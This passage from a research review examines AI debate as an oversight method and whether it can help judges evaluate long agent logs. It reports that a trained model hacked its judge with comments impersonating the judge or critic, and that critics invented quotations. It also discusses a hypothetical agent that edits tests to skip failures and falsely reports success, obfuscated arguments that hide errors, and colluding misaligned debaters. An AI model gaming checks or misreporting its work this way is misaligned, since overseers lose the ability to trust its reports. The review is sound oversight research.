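| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's view without testing it. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment cannot show whether one matters more. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues present these conditions as a hypothesis.

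Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Rejections of correct solutions hardly changed. Rebuttals made little difference. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate.

Another debate researcher objected that this is a scaffolded grader (a grading model with an extra checking step), not adversarial debate. Because the critic gives its honest opinion, the judge never faces a skilled advocate who is knowingly defending a false position. The researcher also objected to the scoring, because macro-F1 favours judges who divide their verdicts more evenly, even if they are guessing.

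Elasky and colleagues agree that their version is collaborative. They chose it because it allows a fair comparison with open consultancy, and they want to train models under both collaborative and adversarial rules. When they recalculated the three gains as plain accuracy, they still found improvements of 8 to 11 points.

That answers the complaint about scoring, but the first objection still limits what the experiment can show. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so a judge who copied the critic would have done about as well. Copying works while the critic is honest, but adversarial training might produce a dishonest critic, and the judge would then have to recognise when the critic was wrong.

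The researchers later added mathematics problems, where the apparent benefit of debate again depended on the baseline. For the gpt-oss pairing, debate beat consultancy by 0.746 to 0.682, but the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the proposer's solution, with no arguments. The proposer's one-sided defence had misled the judge in consultancy, and adding a critic only reversed that effect. In the three successful pairings in the table, debate also beat the solution-only baseline, by 15 to 19 points.

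### People and models as judges of factual claims

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, tests whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs. The debates covered ten technologies unfamiliar to most people, including supersonic airliners. Roughly half of the judges began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims about a more specific point, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

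Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (*p* = 0.028). In consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not significant. The gain from debate is encouraging, but the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy would have risen by almost nine points even if the debate had only made them unsure enough to guess.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. Without instructions to hold a false belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly less accurate when the researchers instructed it to hold a false belief, although they also told it to change its mind if the arguments were good enough.

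Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. The larger models probably had most of these facts already, whereas the human judges did not. If so, the human result resembles those of the hidden-passage experiments, because the debaters had facts that the human judges lacked, even though nobody hid a document from the judges.

### Training debaters on mathematics

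All of these experiments used models that had not been trained on the judge's verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model acts as judge and supplies the reward. Reward hacking occurs when the model being trained learns to earn that reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

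The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. In debate, the same model also played a critic that won whenever the judge rejected the solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

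The baseline model soon learned to hack the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 60% of the way through training, it did so in nearly every solution. The judge's own reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. With debate, the judge's verdicts tracked the true answers for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

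Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. A model trained against an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Kenton and colleagues think that the stability matters more than the two extra points, and this seems right. Developers who have no answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks, so they would not know when to stop the baseline training.

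This success required limiting the critic's length. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer arguments. The researchers then penalised critiques that went over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way. A short limit may also leave a critic too little space to explain a subtle error.

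Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with worse results. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver in that experiment became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. The model could already solve most of the problems in the dataset, so Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (short chunks of text) to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a more capable model. These differences may explain the conflicting results, but nobody has varied them one at a time.

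Longer debates helped only when the judge was very weak. Kenton and colleagues handicapped the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Adding a rebuttal from the solver raised this judge's accuracy almost to that of an ordinary judge that saw one critique. The rebuttal made no difference to the ordinary judge's accuracy, which matches what Elasky and colleagues found. The arguments were poor. Critics facing the handicapped judge invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem, and solvers replied in capital letters.

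Better critics may be hard to train. Kenton and colleagues report that Gould and colleagues (2026), who used best-of-*N* selection as a substitute for training, found that a critic improved accuracy but that optimising it through self-play added little. Kenton and colleagues also trained their own critic using the true answers. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge changed its verdicts too rarely, or too erratically, for the critic to learn what would persuade it.

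## Whether the results carry over to the work of AI agents

The argument that reading-comprehension results do not carry over to agents rests on three differences between judging a story and judging a trajectory:

1. A story is fixed and complete, but an agent's log may omit or misstate what happened.
2. Debate researchers cut each QuALITY question to two options, one of them the agreed answer, but an agent's task may have many acceptable outcomes.
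3. A quotation can settle a question about a plot, but the flaw in an agent's work may be an omission, or many small choices that are bad only in combination.

Debate researchers have raised most of these points themselves. Michael, who worked on the 2023 debates between people, calls reading comprehension a proxy. Researchers use it because repeatable tests of scalable oversight are hard to devise. He also warns that the positive evidence comes from a single domain.

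### What a log can prove

The contrast between a complete story and an incomplete log follows from how agents work, and is not a published objection to debate. In fiction, the text determines the facts. If a story describes Pashkov leaving an invoice on a car seat, he left it there, and a verified quote proves it. An agent's log mixes the agent's messages with tool outputs, which usually come from the software it is operating. A verified quote from a message proves only that the agent wrote it. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a study of agents that negotiate for users, lists claiming an action the agent never performed as one of six kinds of misaligned behaviour. A quote-checking program would therefore have to label each excerpt as a message or a tool output, which is easy because logs already record the difference.

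Omissions from the log are harder to deal with, because a tool can report success when nothing has changed, and an agent can alter things that no tool output mentions. An agent defending its own work also wrote much of the log, whereas neither debater on QuALITY wrote the story. Training on the judge's verdicts would then reward the agent for keeping a persuasive log as well as for doing good work. In the 2026 mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues found comments faked to look like the judge's in single solutions, and a log of thousands of steps has far more room for them.

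Logs also have an advantage over stories, because a judge can often repeat what the agent did. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, a single judge model that decides whether the agent or a defect in the task caused a failure. The researchers tested three models with three levels of access: text only, read-only access, and a sandbox (an isolated environment) where the judge could run code and tests. The best combination used the sandbox and reached near-human agreement, with a kappa of 0.833 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). How much the sandbox helped depended on the model. Weaker models tended to attribute failures to the task and produce plausible defences of the agent.

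*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a failure that running the code once would also have prevented. A critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output when its input was 0. The judge rejected the objection with high confidence, on the mistaken grounds that the code treated 0 as a special case.

A judge cannot repeat some of an agent's steps. For example, a sent email cannot be taken back, and a website may have changed since the agent visited it. A few unreliable checks can even make a judge perform worse, as they did in the fictional-continents experiment in *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*. Where a log depends on the agent's word, it is therefore weaker evidence than a story, but it may be stronger where the judge can repeat the step.

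### Many acceptable outcomes

Li and colleagues imagine a research agent whose judge has no official answer to look for. Proposer-critic debate partly solves this problem, because the judge can rule on a specific objection instead of choosing between two complete answers.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder defends it by tracing the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system uses a different version of the library. The judge now only has to look up a version number, which has one right answer even though there are many good ways to write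 the program.

Settling a narrow question in a debate doesn't always settle the larger one. In pilot debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right final answer through illogical steps, so a critic could refute a step without showing that the answer was wrong. With agents, people may disagree about whether a right answer reached the wrong way is a failure. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which tests judges of customer-support agents, instructs one of its judges to treat it as a failure, but a customer who got the refund they wanted might not see it that way.

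Ambiguous instructions can also make it easier for a critic to win. Elasky and colleagues, who cleaned up 552 coding tasks with ambiguous descriptions, argue that debate amplifies this kind of fault in the answer key. If the tests accept only one reading of the task, a critic can win by truthfully saying that a reasonable program will fail them, without finding a defect in the program.

Michael raises the more basic problem that a user's instructions may not express what the user wants, and a judge who is not the user cannot see the difference. Debaters can't tell which arguments are relevant without knowing the user's values, which vary from person to person. Users may also be wrong about what they want. For example, a debate might establish that an agent deleted a folder without settling whether it should have. The objection is strong for tasks that depend on what the user wants, but much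 weaker when the dispute is about a fact.

### An agent reports that all tests pass

Whether the results carry over depends heavily on the type of flaw. In a hypothetical case, a coding agent has to make an online shop resend failed payment requests. It leaves a million-token log and reports that all tests pass. A critic has the whole log, but the judge sees only excerpts.

Suppose three tests kept failing, and the agent edited the test file so that the testing software skipped them. The edit takes up one line of the log, and when the critic quotes that line, the judge can see that the agent's report is misleading. This case is much like a QuALITY question, and the hidden-passage results are a reasonable guide to it.

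Now suppose that every test passes, but the agent never checked whether a resent request charges the customer twice. The critic can't quote a line from the log to prove that the check is missing. It can only claim so, and the agent could refute the claim by quoting the line that shows the check. If the agent quotes nothing, that is some evidence for the critic, but only if the agent would have found such a line had it existed. The critic would do better to write the missing test and let the judge run it.

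Elasky and colleagues report a real case like this. A program had to build a tree (a branching diagram) with *n* points and a required total *s*. It rejected totals below *n*, but it should have rejected all totals below 2*n* − 1, the smallest possible total. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and one easy case, and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a failing case, *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, for which no tree exists because the minimum is 5. The judge worked this out for itself and changed its verdict. A critic can sometimes help the judge notice an omission.

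A poor design is harder to expose. Suppose payments work, but over sixty steps the agent copied its code for resending requests into fourteen files, with small differences. Each edit looks reasonable, but the next programmer who changes the payment rules will have to find and change every copy. Elasky and colleagues expect agents' trajectories to contain inconsistencies that "look fine at any single step". The critic can count the copies, and the judge can confirm the number with a search, but deciding whether they make the work unacceptable takes judgement, and other design flaws can't be counted.

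Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a related tactic from debates between people, in which a debater makes claims that are each true but together misleading. The remedy was to let the honest debater move the debate to the separate question of which answer the claims as a whole support. A critic could use the same move against the fourteen copies, but the judge would then have to weigh much more than one excerpt.

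### A log too long to read

Long agent logs create a real information gap for the judge, whereas the QuALITY experiments created one artificially by hiding the story. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that earlier debate researchers mainly used an information gap to simulate a gap in capability. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) points out that users remain responsible for work they delegate, although an agent can do more than they can follow. Kenton and colleagues write that a single attempt at a task can reach millions of tokens, which makes fast human judgement impractical. A person judging such a log will see only excerpts or summaries of it, much like the judge in a hidden-passage experiment.

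The amounts of text are very different, though. In the 2023 debates between people, judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story. For a story of 6,300 tokens, that is

0.035 × 6,300 ≈ 220 tokens.

The same 220 tokens would be 0.022% of a million-token log. To show the judge 3.5% of the log, the debaters would have to quote 35,000 tokens, more than five times the length of the whole story.

This matters a great deal for the fourteen copies but little for the skipped tests, since one line proves they were skipped however long the log is. The debaters also have to find the evidence before they can quote it. Even with short stories, the most common problem in debates that went wrong was that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. A log more than 150 times as long will probably make this problem worse.

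A judge who can read the whole log may not need a debate. In the 2024 experiments with hidden articles, every judge did best when given the article. Models can read much faster than people, so the results most plausibly carry over when the judge is a person, or when the log is too long even for a model. A critic might still help a judge who has read everything, but in that setting Elasky and colleagues saw gains only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's claims.

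### Errors that neither debater can find

In the payment example, the critic knows what is wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often keep the critic from finding the flaw by making an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a few false steps hidden in it. When dishonest debaters did this in debates between people on physics questions, both sides knew that the conclusion was false, but neither knew where the mistake was.

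Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors are extremely hard to find. A dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who can't factor the number can't always tell which. They think a judge might see through this trick. The dishonest arguments about physics were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

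A dishonest debater builds such an argument by picking a claim that would support the false answer and has about an even chance of being true, arguing for it, and repeating this many times. The honest debater can reply only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. If one of 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has only a 2% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can verify only arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors.

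A program that an agent builds over a thousand steps may contain a bug that neither the agent nor an equally able critic can locate, even if the agent is honest. Debates about short stories are unlikely to expose this kind of problem, because both debaters can search the entire text.

### Protocols that reject fragile arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the critic does not have to find the error. In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

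Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using not much more computation than Alice, can always produce probabilities that she cannot distinguish from the truth, so hiding an error no longer helps her. For a pull request, Alice has to supply enough tests to show that her program is probably correct even if Bob doubts each test individually.

The protocol rejects some correct arguments because it requires Alice's argument to be stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not have a large effect on the main claim. A July 2026 revision changed the definition of stability to fix an error in the main theorem. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on hers.

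The protocol in Li and colleagues (October 2026) covers the same class of problems and removes both weaknesses. Honesty is the best strategy on each individual question, whatever the opponent does. In their example, Alice is the research agent. She claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most papers in the field support it, and she puts the share at two thirds. If the true share is no more than half, she has wrongly listed at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting her. Bob picks one of her listed papers at random, and his chance of picking a false one is at least

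(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

Bob does not need to know in advance which papers are false. But if Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single false one would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive to individual errors, and she then loses.

The sensitivity of an argument, written ρ, is 4 in the two-thirds example. For an argument that needs every one of *n* subclaims to be true, it is *n*. If the debate divides claims in this way for *d* levels, it catches a false claim with a probability of at least

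1 ÷ ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate has a 1/64 chance of catching the falsehood, so about 190 separate debates would give a 95% chance of catching it. By comparison, a full check with 99 subclaims at each level would cover 99³, or about 970,000, final claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking people questions.

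Much of an agent's work has the structure that these protocols handle worst. If a payment system fails whenever any one of a thousand steps is wrong, ρ is 1,000, and sampling offers little advantage over checking everything. The agent would have to organise its evidence differently, for instance by running several independent tests of each function, so that no single error decides the outcome. If it could not, it would lose debates about sound work. That is safer than approving bad work, but developers might not tolerate it for long. The proofs also assume the judge answers the final questions correctly, so they offer no protection when the log omits the relevant fact.

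In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play prover-estimator debate on QuALITY questions. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play instead of reasoning truthfully. However, they had only a billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Guan and Hou argue that scale does not fully explain the failure, but an experiment with such a small model cannot establish that.

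### The nearest experiments

A non-exhaustive literature search in December 2026 found no experiment in which a judge evaluated debates about real agent trajectories. The closest studies include either a debate or a judge of trajectories, but not both.

In *SWE-Debate* (2025), agents debate where the fault in a program is and how to fix it, and the researchers measure how often the first fix works. The debate helps produce the fix, and no judge rules on a finished log. Pisupati and colleagues had people assess a judge model's critiques of agent trajectories, but no opposing model answered the critiques.

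*trajectory-judge* compares a judge that sees every thought, tool call and result with one that sees only the agent's goal and its final answer. The judge with only the goal and answer had a false-alarm rate of 33%, even though it was told that being unable to verify an answer was not evidence of a fault. This suggests that judges need evidence from the log, but it does not show that debaters would select that evidence well.

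Elasky and colleagues list debates over coding agents' trajectories among their next steps, to find out whether a critic can help a judge catch undocumented edits, attempts to game the reward, and cover-ups. Their existing experiments cover one answer at a time. Kenton and colleagues say developers most need methods like debate for tasks such as summarising coding agents' trajectories, but they tested only competition mathematics. For tasks without an answer key, they suggest measuring success with a more powerful judge model that is not used in training.

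They also warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win. Two copies of an already misaligned agent could collude to fool the judge. For this reason, they would train models to debate before relying on debate to catch bad behaviour in deployed agents.
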